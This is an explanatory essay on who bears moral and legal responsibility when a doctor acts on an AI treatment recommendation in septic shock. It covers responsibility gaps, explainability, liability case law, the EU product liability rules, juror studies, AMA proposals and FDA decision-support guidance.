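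Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, are less troubled. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. They would accept AI failures in the same way if the makers kept the risk as low as technology allows and protected each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, whereas people disagree about the standards for AI. This reply is persuasive for treatment recommenders, because nobody has established how often their advice is wrong.

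People can also be blamed when they don't deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about the faulty equipment that started the accident. Press coverage nevertheless focused on human error.

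Elish objects that the public story left out designers, managers and regulators who had as much control or more, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. She also describes a medical case in which the operators escaped most of the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its technicians were mostly spared, partly because the machine gave no sign of the malfunction, and partly because investigators had already identified the manufacturer's fault by the time the story became public.

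The septic-shock case has more in common with Three Mile Island. The harm is immediately obvious, the doctor's name is on the order, and he saw the recommendation before he acted. Anyone reviewing the chart will find his decision far more easily than a developer's choice of training data. Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often this happens to clinicians. But Elish identifies the conditions that make it likely, and a busy intensive care unit has most of them. Lawyers have a related term, "liability sink", for a clinician who absorbs the legal consequences.

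### Sharing responsibility in advance

Critics of the responsibility gap reply that blame is not a fixed quantity that has to go to one person. If the hospital ran a faulty data feed and the doctor ignored the monitor, both did wrong, and the hospital's failure does not excuse the doctor's. By the same reasoning, a doctor who did nothing wrong need not be blamed just because a patient was harmed and the developer is hard to reach.

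When several parties share the blame, each can shift it to the others. Forward-looking responsibility is meant to prevent this by giving people duties before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it active responsibility and describe two ways it can fail. People may not realise that they have a duty, like a manager who sincerely believes that a product's side effects are not her concern. Or they may know their duty but lack the training or motivation to carry it out, or the strength to resist pressure from superiors.

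Both failures are easy to imagine in a hospital. The developer may assume the hospital will test the software on local patients, while the hospital assumes the developer already has. A junior doctor may know she should question a recommendation but work on a unit where seniors expect her to follow it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement of people and software around human reasons and abilities, which they call meaningful human control. In practice, a named person would have to be responsible for checking the data feed, and the doctor would need the time and information to disagree. Without these conditions, it is unfair to make the doctor the final safeguard, and doing so does little to protect the patient.

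### Whether he must understand how the model works

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* asks how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they do not fully understand. If the knowledge condition for moral responsibility required full understanding, almost no clinician could meet it for a machine-learned tool.

The philosopher Alex John London thinks the demand is mistaken. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes his argument that the opacity of machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". Doctors often know only partly why a treatment works. In his view, careful testing of whether it works matters most, and patients suffer when people value explanations above such tests.

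The comparison with drugs suggests that clinicians can be responsible for a treatment without knowing its mechanism. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* lists paracetamol among the treatments that clinicians use without fully understanding how they work. This doesn't lead us to excuse a doctor who prescribes an overdose, or to consider an ordinary prescription reckless. The doctor knows what the drug does, at what dose, and in which patients it is dangerous.

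But the comparison sets a high standard for AI tools. Regulators and doctors accept a drug with an unknown mechanism because trials have measured its effects on patients. No such trials have tested the AI Clinician, so London's argument doesn't justify a doctor in following it blindly. A model's accuracy can also change with the patients, the data feed or a software update, whereas paracetamol is the same molecule in every hospital. And a drug trial tests one treatment, but a recommender proposes different treatments for different patients, so researchers would have to test its whole policy for choosing treatments.

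Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism is a more general account of when a doctor may believe an opaque system. According to *From understanding to justifying*, the theory holds that people have better grounds for trusting an algorithm's output if the process behind it is reliable, which they can judge from how developers designed, tested and maintained it. The theory allows for occasional errors. Most doctors come to trust paracetamol in the same way, through trials, manufacturing standards and years of safety monitoring.

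A tool may be reliable without the doctor having any reason to think so. If he follows it anyway and the patient does well, he was lucky. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* holds that a physician using a sepsis predictor in intensive care should have well-grounded beliefs about the tool before acting on its predictions. A tool can also be reliable on average but unreliable for a group the patient belongs to. The doctor can ask about either problem without following the mathematics, but he needs someone else to give him the answers.

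Others think that opacity does harm that good test results cannot make up for. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports an objection from Grote and Berens that machine learning detects correlations, not causes, which makes a system nobody can interpret dangerous and could erode patients' trust in doctors. The objection is strong against a recommender trained only on past records, because of confounding by indication, but weaker once a randomised trial has shown that patients do better with the tool.

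To consent to a treatment, patients need to know its likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives. A doctor can explain these for norepinephrine whatever software he uses. *Ethical Implications of New Technologies in the Care and Decision-Making* (Palomo Navarro, Ferrando Sánchez et al., 2025) says that a critically ill patient's autonomy may suffer if neither the relatives nor the doctors fully understand an algorithm's reasoning. But patients agree to take paracetamol without hearing how it works, so that kind of understanding cannot be essential to consent.

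The husband might need to hear that the AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival, not on whether survivors could walk or live at home. If the woman had told him that she cared more about independence than about a longer life, the tool's recommendation would rest on a goal she did not share. A doctor can learn this without knowing how the model calculates anything, and he needs to know it to properly seek consent for a plan that depends on the tool.

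Opacity may also be avoidable. Cynthia Rudin argues that an interpretable model can, in principle, replace any opaque one. London replies that interpretable models often take much longer to train. If a hospital could have had an equally accurate model that doctors can understand, the people who chose the opaque one should have to justify it.

### The 2026 JAMA viewpoint and a duty to defer

All of this assumes that a clinician's judgement adds something. On August 17, 2026, *JAMA* published a viewpoint called *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They predict that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in five cognitive tasks, and expect it to be ready for "maybe many" such workflows by 2030, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework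 for physicians amid rapid tech progress* and a summary by epocrates. Physical procedures would still need clinicians.

According to Medical Economics, their argument relies partly on research in which having a person check the work of a better-performing AI made the results worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that physician-AI teams did no better than AI alone. The viewpoint's two explanations are that experts tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that doctors who rely on AI may lose skill.

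Two of the four authors have direct commercial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and his father Vinod founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures. A separate Khosla Ventures essay by Vinod, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, discloses his investment in a primary-care start-up that his son co-founded, where doctors supervise AI assistants. Fitt Insider reports that Vinod also backs OpenAI. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad finds the prediction plausible and responds to the conflict of interest by saying that most *JAMA* essays have authors who profit from what they recommend. That is a fair criticism of the journal, but it doesn't justify taking the forecast on trust.

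If the prediction came true, clinicians might have an ethical duty to defer to a tool's advice even when they disagree with it. The usual argument, that the tool is right more often than the doctor, isn't quite enough to establish this duty. Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree about 100 patients, the tool is right in 70 cases and the doctor in the other 30, and all mistakes are equally serious. Always deferring gives 70 correct decisions. If the doctor overrides the tool 40 times and is right in 24 of them, the total rises to 78. If the doctor is right in only 12, it falls to 54. Overriding helps whenever the doctor is right in more than half of the cases he overrides, even if the tool is better overall.

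A duty to defer would therefore depend on how well doctors choose when to override, which could vary from task to task. A doctor who knows that a reading is out of date has a good reason to override, but one with only a vague feeling that the dose is wrong may not.

Several physicians have disputed the prediction. Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that many of the studies measure steps such as choosing a test or following a guideline, often with simulated patients, and that improving these steps does not guarantee healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) also cautions that most comparisons use written cases and do not establish safety in real care.

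Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, concedes that AI will often outperform doctors when it receives a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he thinks the viewpoint leaves out what physicians do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment. He had also cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople supplied the facts.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied, in a response that Wachter published, that the Oxford participants were describing someone else's illness. They pointed instead to a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and made better treatment recommendations than physicians who had access to its advice. This is stronger evidence than written cases provide, but the physicians may not have read the advice, and the study compared recommendations, not patient outcomes. It also has little bearing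 on a sedated woman who cannot answer questions.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, took a firmer line in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that "physicians have to be in the loop". He asked whether people with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His question is about patients' preferences and doesn't establish whether a doctor's involvement makes them safer.

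Nobody has shown that following a recommender saves lives in septic shock, so the published evidence comes nowhere near supporting a duty to defer to one on norepinephrine. Evidence that did support such a duty would also change who should answer for a bad result. According to epocrates, regulation and liability are still based on the assumption that a human supervises. A doctor who had to follow the tool and also took the blame when it failed would be in the position Elish describes in aviation, where regulators treat automation as superior until something goes wrong and then expect the pilot to do better. He would still have to check that the data were current, talk to the husband and watch for complications, but the main responsibility for the choice of drug would belong to the people who tested the tool and required him to follow it.

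## Who is legally liable when a patient is harmed

Suppose the woman's husband sues on her behalf over the brain damage that followed the norepinephrine. The court has to decide whether anyone owes her compensation, not how much blame the doctor deserves. Judges and juries compare a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague, so an inexperienced doctor who did his best can still be liable. Even a careless doctor is not liable unless his carelessness caused harm.

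### What her lawyers must prove

Most claims against clinicians are for negligence. In the United States and in England and Wales, the claimant has to prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, that the clinician breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

A doctor who takes charge of a patient's treatment takes on a duty of care, so that duty is rarely in dispute. It is less obvious that an AI developer who never met the patient owes one too.

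A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. A choice that was reasonable at the time is not a breach, even if it turns out badly. Each side usually calls doctors as expert witnesses. The husband's expert might say that a competent doctor would have given the rest of the fluid first. The doctor's expert might answer that the guideline only suggests this order, based on very low-certainty evidence, and that competent doctors sometimes start a vasopressor earlier.

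Many claims that otherwise look strong fail on causation. The claimant must usually show that, more likely than not, the patient would have avoided the harm but for the breach. Suppose a doctor negligently withholds a treatment that would have lowered a patient's risk of death from 30 to 20 percent, and the patient dies. Of every 30 such patients who die without the treatment, 10 would have lived with it, so the chance that it would have saved this patient is one in three. On those figures alone, the claim fails. It would succeed only if the breach had more than doubled the risk. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, but English courts have refused to do so in medical negligence cases.

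Judges are also wary of deciding causation from statistics. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) describes how an English court considered the doubling test in a case about oral contraceptives and blood clots. She notes that the test needs sound and complete data, and that risk figures for an AI tool are often too general to show what happened to one patient.

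AI also makes it harder to establish what would have happened otherwise. If, without the recommendation, the doctor would have started norepinephrine ten minutes later, the woman might have developed the same abnormal heart rhythm. A claim against the developer could then fail even if the recommendation was wrong.

### Why the law can favour ignoring good advice

In 2019, the American legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen set out eight scenarios in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* and asked when the doctor would probably be liable. They assumed that a patient is harmed whenever the doctor makes the wrong choice.

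| AI advice | Is it correct for this patient? | What the doctor does | Patient | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Unharmed | No liability |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Harmed | Liability |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Harmed | No liability |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Unharmed | No liability |
| Unusual care | Yes | Follows | Unharmed | No liability |
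| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects | Harmed | No liability |
| Unusual care | No | Follows | Harmed | Liability |
| Unusual care | No | Rejects | Unharmed | No liability |

The doctor is liable in only two rows of the table, and in both he departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. A doctor who gives standard care is not liable in any row, whatever the software recommends.

Suppose a tool recommends unusual treatment for 100 patients and is right for 70 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms 30 patients and may be liable to all of them, while a doctor who always gives the usual treatment harms 70 and is liable to none. Price, Gerke and Cohen therefore concluded that the legally safest use of AI was to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. A tool used only this way cannot improve treatment.

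The table works best where one treatment is clearly standard. In septic shock, a court could find both more fluid and early norepinephrine acceptable, and the doctor would then not be negligent for choosing either. He could still be negligent in carrying out the plan, for instance by failing to monitor the patient's heart rhythm.

The results would also change if using AI became part of the standard of care, a possibility that Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises for American doctors. A doctor could then be liable for rejecting correct but unusual AI advice, and might not be liable for following incorrect advice. Berz quotes a 2019 prediction by Froomkin and colleagues that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines are demonstrably better than doctors. She disagrees that better average performance is enough to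 justify such a requirement.

### Declining to follow a machine in England

English courts start from *Bolam* (1957), in which a man was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him a relaxant drug or restrained him. Medical opinion was divided on both precautions, and the doctors were not negligent because they had followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a custom that new research or better technology has made indefensible.

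Under these tests, the doctor in the septic-shock case could probably defend either treatment. Some responsible doctors would give the rest of the fluid first and others would start norepinephrine, and the guideline gives both groups a logical basis for their choice.

Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. A tool that beats the average doctor may not beat this doctor with this patient, and a gain across the whole population can hide worse results for a minority. She argues that a duty could arise if three conditions hold:

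- The tool has regulatory approval and suits the patient.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues treatment guidance for the health service, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation.

Even then, the doctor could depart from the advice with a good explanation. Berz suggests it might be enough to show that the patient differed from those the tool was designed for, or that there was evidence of bias in its training data. General unease would not be enough. Similarly, a doctor who departs from a guideline without explanation already risks a finding of negligence in the English courts.

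The condition about understanding is the least convincing part of Berz's proposal. She suggests that feature-importance displays could help to meet it, but these do not show whether a treatment helps. Endorsement by a body that has examined the evidence would give the doctor a much better reason to follow the advice. No court has adopted Berz's framework, and it covers diagnostic and other analytical models, not large language models.

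She also considers doctors who follow AI advice that turns out to be wrong. Following an endorsed tool would normally count as reasonable practice. The doctor would have less protection after using the tool outside its intended purpose, knowing that its results were inconsistent, or ignoring examination findings that contradicted it. Where a mistake could be fatal and the tool's reasoning can't be understood, the doctor might have to check its conclusion by conventional means. If those checks supported the conclusion, relying on it would generally be reasonable even though the tool was opaque.

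In the septic-shock case, no such body has endorsed the recommender, so "the computer recommended it" would be a weak defence on its own. The doctor would need the same clinical reasons that he owes her husband.

A tool's weaknesses may also affect what doctors have to tell patients. Under *Montgomery* (2015), doctors must disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Berz argues that this can include a tool's known tendency to perform worse in a group the patient belongs to. For example, if a hospital knew that its software missed more cases of low oxygen in patients with darker skin, a doctor relying on it might have to tell those patients. She thinks the duty probably does not arise merely because nobody has tested the software in that group.

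### When the records are missing

The husband may struggle to prove what the software displayed, because the hospital controls the record, the developer controls the model, and an update may have replaced the version that made the recommendation.

Lawyers sometimes argue that an accident "speaks for itself", meaning that it would not ordinarily happen without carelessness. Berz doubts that this argument will often succeed in cases involving AI, because even a well-tested tool produces false positives and false negatives, and several organisations usually share control of it.

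Missing records can count against a defendant. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to take required noise measurements, so the court judged the worker's evidence about noise more favourably. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge refused to draw an adverse inference from a missing call log because there had been no duty to keep it. Berz argues that courts could apply the approach in *Keefe* to hospitals that fail to keep an AI tool's outputs, particularly where regulations require them to.

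The doctor's notes matter for the same reason. If he wrote that the software recommended norepinephrine, that he confirmed the blood pressure on the monitor, and that he was worried about fluid in her lungs, his expert witness can defend that reasoning. If he recorded only the dose, he may have to reconstruct his reasons years later.

### The hospital's own mistakes

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, even if its managers did nothing wrong, under a rule called vicarious liability. In an English National Health Service (NHS) hospital, patients normally bring the claim against the NHS trust that runs it, and the trust's indemnity scheme pays. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their mistakes.

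Vicarious liability makes a hospital answer for its employees' negligence, but software is not an employee. If a doctor acts reasonably on a bad AI recommendation, the hospital is not vicariously liable for the doctor's decision, because the doctor was not negligent. Phillip Morgan, a legal scholar whom Berz cites, has proposed a statute that would extend vicarious liability to AI.

The hospital can also be negligent itself. If managers knew that blood pressure readings reached the software twenty minutes late and did nothing about it, the woman's lawyers could sue over that failure even if the doctor met the standard of care. They could make a similar argument if the hospital copied another hospital's alert threshold without testing it and staff then missed her sepsis.

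In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, an article from a British law firm, Phillips (2026) argues that the people who buy software for a hospital have some obligation to patients and doctors to assess and monitor it. This seems right, because a doctor with a few minutes to choose a treatment cannot assess the software. But English courts have not yet decided how much testing a reasonable hospital must do.

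Legislation can make negligence claims against hospitals easier to argue. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a new California law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI. If a hospital disciplined doctors for rejecting an AI system's advice, a patient's lawyers might cite the breach of that duty as evidence of negligence.

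### The developer and the small print

A patient can sue a developer for negligence, for example over careless testing or false claims about accuracy. The patient can also sue under strict product liability, which requires proof that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. American lawyers usually distinguish defects in manufacture, design and warnings.

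Product liability claims against the developers of AI tools face several obstacles in the United States. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A manufacturer can usually satisfy its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient, so a clear statement of a tool's limits may protect the developer and weaken the doctor's legal position. Federal law also blocks many claims about devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review, but most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding review that generally does not block such claims.

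Developers can use contracts to limit their liability. A licence may state that the doctor makes the decisions and the software only supports them. It may also contain an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A developer with enough bargaining power can use such a clause to make a hospital pay for claims about the developer's own software.

The wording of a licensing agreement can affect whether a developer is held liable. In 2023, a wrongful death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities reached the Alabama Supreme Court (SC-2022-0847). Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

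That result concerns one developer, one agreement and one state's law, so it does not make all AI developers immune. It also does not prove that the doctor was negligent. But almost every decision support tool, including the recommender in the septic-shock case, leaves the final decision to a clinician. If other courts gave such clauses the same effect, a developer could avoid many claims with standard wording that the patient never saw.

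Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, however, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was describing AI in general, so his remark is limited evidence about medical software, where a licensed professional stands between the product and the patient.

In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but Phillips reports that courts have held software not to be a product under the Act. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how existing law applies to new technology, addressed this in a consultation draft in early 2026 and planned to release its final statement in July. According to Phillips, the taskforce took the view in the draft that the Act covers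 AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not AI supplied on its own.

This distinction could produce odd results in intensive care. The woman might have a strict liability claim if the norepinephrine recommendation came from software inside an infusion pump, but she would probably have to prove negligence if the same model ran on the unit's computer. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review this area.

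Phillips also reports the Taskforce's argument for keeping negligence central to liability. Negligence lets a court examine everyone's conduct, so the court can find against both a hospital that installed a tool carelessly and a developer that exaggerated the tool's accuracy. The disadvantage is that, with no body of cases on medical AI, neither doctors nor hospitals know exactly what standard they have to meet.

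### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a remote server. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers under the directive. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

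Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Claims about older software will still fall under the 1985 directive it replaces, so two hospitals could face different rules over similar tools for years.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong recommendation would not necessarily prove a defect, because every prediction tool makes some mistakes. The woman's lawyers would have a stronger case if the software performed much worse than its developer claimed, or failed in a group of patients the developer had marketed it for.

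The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

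Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect came from an update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. This matters for sepsis software because an update can abruptly change what a score means. Manufacturers still have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

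National law still decides whether the doctor or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Berz thinks existing law may fill part of the gap. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the EU's highest court allowed national judges to rely on circumstantial evidence in a vaccine case where direct scientific proof was unavailable. She argues that similar reasoning could help patients when records about an AI system are missing. In Germany, breaking a law meant to protect patients can support a claim for damages, so a hospital's failure to meet its duties under the AI Act might support such a claim.

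### How jurors react when AI was right

Few courts have decided cases like the one in this example, but researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI recommendation on a drug dose. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor. Two later experiments concern radiologists who missed something on a scan.

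In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9 percent of participants sided with the plaintiff in the brain case and 78.7 percent in the lung case. Participants were more lenient when the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake in each version.

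Participants also tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This makes sense because an alert is weaker evidence of disease when most alerts are false, as they were with both versions of the Epic model. A juror who knew this could better understand why a doctor did not act on one alert, although the doctor would still need a good reason for dismissing it.

In a 2026 experiment in *Nature Health*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality that AI had flagged. About 75 percent found a breach of the standard of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with about 53 percent if the radiologist had first read it alone and then again with the AI.

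The second radiologist had visibly formed an independent opinion, which may be why participants judged the same error less harshly. But Everett and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from having doctors answer before they saw the AI's opinion. Having radiologists read twice could therefore reduce a hospital's legal risk without making patients safer.

These experiments are an uncertain guide to real trials. Participants read a short description, but they do not hear expert witnesses, watch a doctor being cross-examined or deliberate for hours with other jurors. The radiology cases are simpler than the septic-shock case because everyone knows afterwards that the bleed or cancer was there, whereas nobody can check whether a different first treatment would have prevented the woman's brain damage. In England, a judge normally decides medical negligence claims without a jury. In the United States,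 most claims end before trial, but lawyers' expectations about juries can still affect how much a hospital or insurer offers to settle.

### Proposals to protect doctors

Medical Protection, a British non-profit that supports doctors facing legal claims, has warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink". In a paper that Phillips summarises, it says that a doctor who rejects good AI advice may be accused of negligence, and one who follows bad advice may be the easiest person to sue, despite having little control over the software. Medical Protection wants the law changed, and contrasts English law with the EU's new directive.

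The second danger is more serious than the first under current English law since, according to Berz, doctors have no general duty to follow AI. In an NHS hospital, the trust would normally pay any compensation, not the doctor. Doctors in private practice have less of this institutional protection. Even when the trust pays, a lawsuit can lead to years of stress and questions from an employer or licensing body.

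The American Medical Association (AMA) has made the most detailed recent proposals. In comments on the White House's AI action plan, it told the US government that liability should be "appropriately apportioned" and that physicians' liability for AI errors should be limited. It later released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks, on October 13, 2026. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework assigns accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria closely resemble the knowledge and control conditions for moral blame.

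A separate brief on liability followed on October 29. AMA officials presented it as a call for clear accountability that would protect patients and support responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that it gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities. The brief mainly argues that physicians should not be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when they do not control much of its development and deployment. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

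The AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, went further on November 9. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association will seek laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. If a defective product harms a patient, the policy would hold the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants protection for physicians who use a product as intended, and wants hospitals, insurers and vendors held responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular tool. The policy would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

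The proposal on compulsory tools is persuasive, because an organisation that takes away a doctor's choice should be responsible for the consequences. The AMA also has a good argument when a recommendation depends on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. Its argument is weaker when the doctor could have found the error by looking at the bedside monitor. Using a product "as intended" should include making such checks, because otherwise the law would protect careless use.

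Legal protection for doctors who reject AI advice could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Suppose a reliable tool correctly warns of sepsis and a doctor dismisses the warning without examining the patient. The tool was not defective, so its maker would owe nothing, and a broad law might protect the doctor too. Under a narrower law, rejecting AI advice would not in itself be negligent, but courts could still decide whether the doctor otherwise gave reasonable care, such as by examining the patient.

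Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems, because flaws in an opaque system can be hard to identify. AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. These positions on regulation also affect lawsuits, since monitoring can reveal a pattern of failures that one patient's lawyers would struggle to find.

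Patients have the most to lose if these groups succeed in passing liability to one another. Phillips points out that patients don't choose whether an AI tool is used, and may find it hard to pursue a developer that is insolvent or based in another country. Compulsory insurance would help with insolvency, but the patient would still have to prove a defect or negligence. A law that ended claims against doctors before patients had a workable claim against developers would leave injured people worse off.

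Berz raises two alternatives for cases where nobody can establish whose error caused the harm. Under proportionate liability, each party would pay according to its share of responsibility. A no-fault scheme would compensate patients without requiring them to prove negligence, as some countries already do for medical injuries. This would suit the woman in this case, who needs care for her brain damage whether or not anyone can explain the recommendation. But it could weaken the incentive to build and use software carefully, unless developers and hospitals with worse safety records had to pay more into the scheme.

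## What regulators and professional bodies require

Courts usually get involved only after a patient has been harmed. Regulators can act earlier by controlling which software developers may sell and how hospitals may use it. Most of their rules apply to developers and hospitals, while the doctor in the septic-shock case answers mainly to his licensing body.

| Rule or guidance | Who should act on it | Binding or advice | Date |
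|---|---|---|---|
| US test for exempt software | Developers | The statute binds, the FDA's guidance on it is advice | Current guidance from January 2026 |
| Section 1557 rule on decision tools | US hospitals and clinicians who receive federal health funding | Binding | May 1, 2025 |
| California AB 1979 | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices | Binding | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 503 | Developers and deployers | Binding | January 1, 2027 |
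| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers and hospitals | Binding | August 2, 2028 for medical devices |
| General Medical Council standards | UK doctors | Professional duties, enforced through registration | January 2024 |
| FSMB and AMA guidance | US medical boards and doctors | Advice | 2024 to 2026 |

### The FDA's test for exempt software

In the United States, software meant to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support tools. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which an exempt tool must meet:

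1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from monitoring systems.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

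These criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation is not binding, and a developer may meet the criteria in another way. A developer who wrongly treats a device as exempt risks enforcement action for selling it without the required authorisation. The criteria place no duty on the clinician who uses the software.

The first criterion excludes much intensive care software. The FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information but repeated measurements as a pattern. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration is therefore a device.

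For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data used to build and test it came from patients like theirs. The software should also flag patient data that are missing or look wrong.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because clinicians cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether its developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the advice.

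The basis for a recommendation can be open to review and still be unsound. For example, if a developer disclosed that a recommender was trained only on past records, a doctor who understood confounding by indication could reasonably conclude that the evidence was weak.

### Urgent decisions in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. The main changes concern urgent decisions and tools that offer only one recommendation.

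| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for urgent decisions | Fails the third criterion, and time pressure also counts under the fourth | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Tool that gives one specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails the third, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria |

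In the earlier version, the FDA (2022) reasoned that software for urgent decisions directs a clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. It now reasons that the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the result is the same. In a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that time pressure still counts under the fourth criterion and listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device.

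Neither version defines an urgent decision, so developers have to work from examples. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event can avoid enforcement, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt.

The recommender in the septic-shock case would be a medical device because the doctor has only a few minutes to decide. The leniency for single recommendations would not apply, since the guideline allows more than one treatment.

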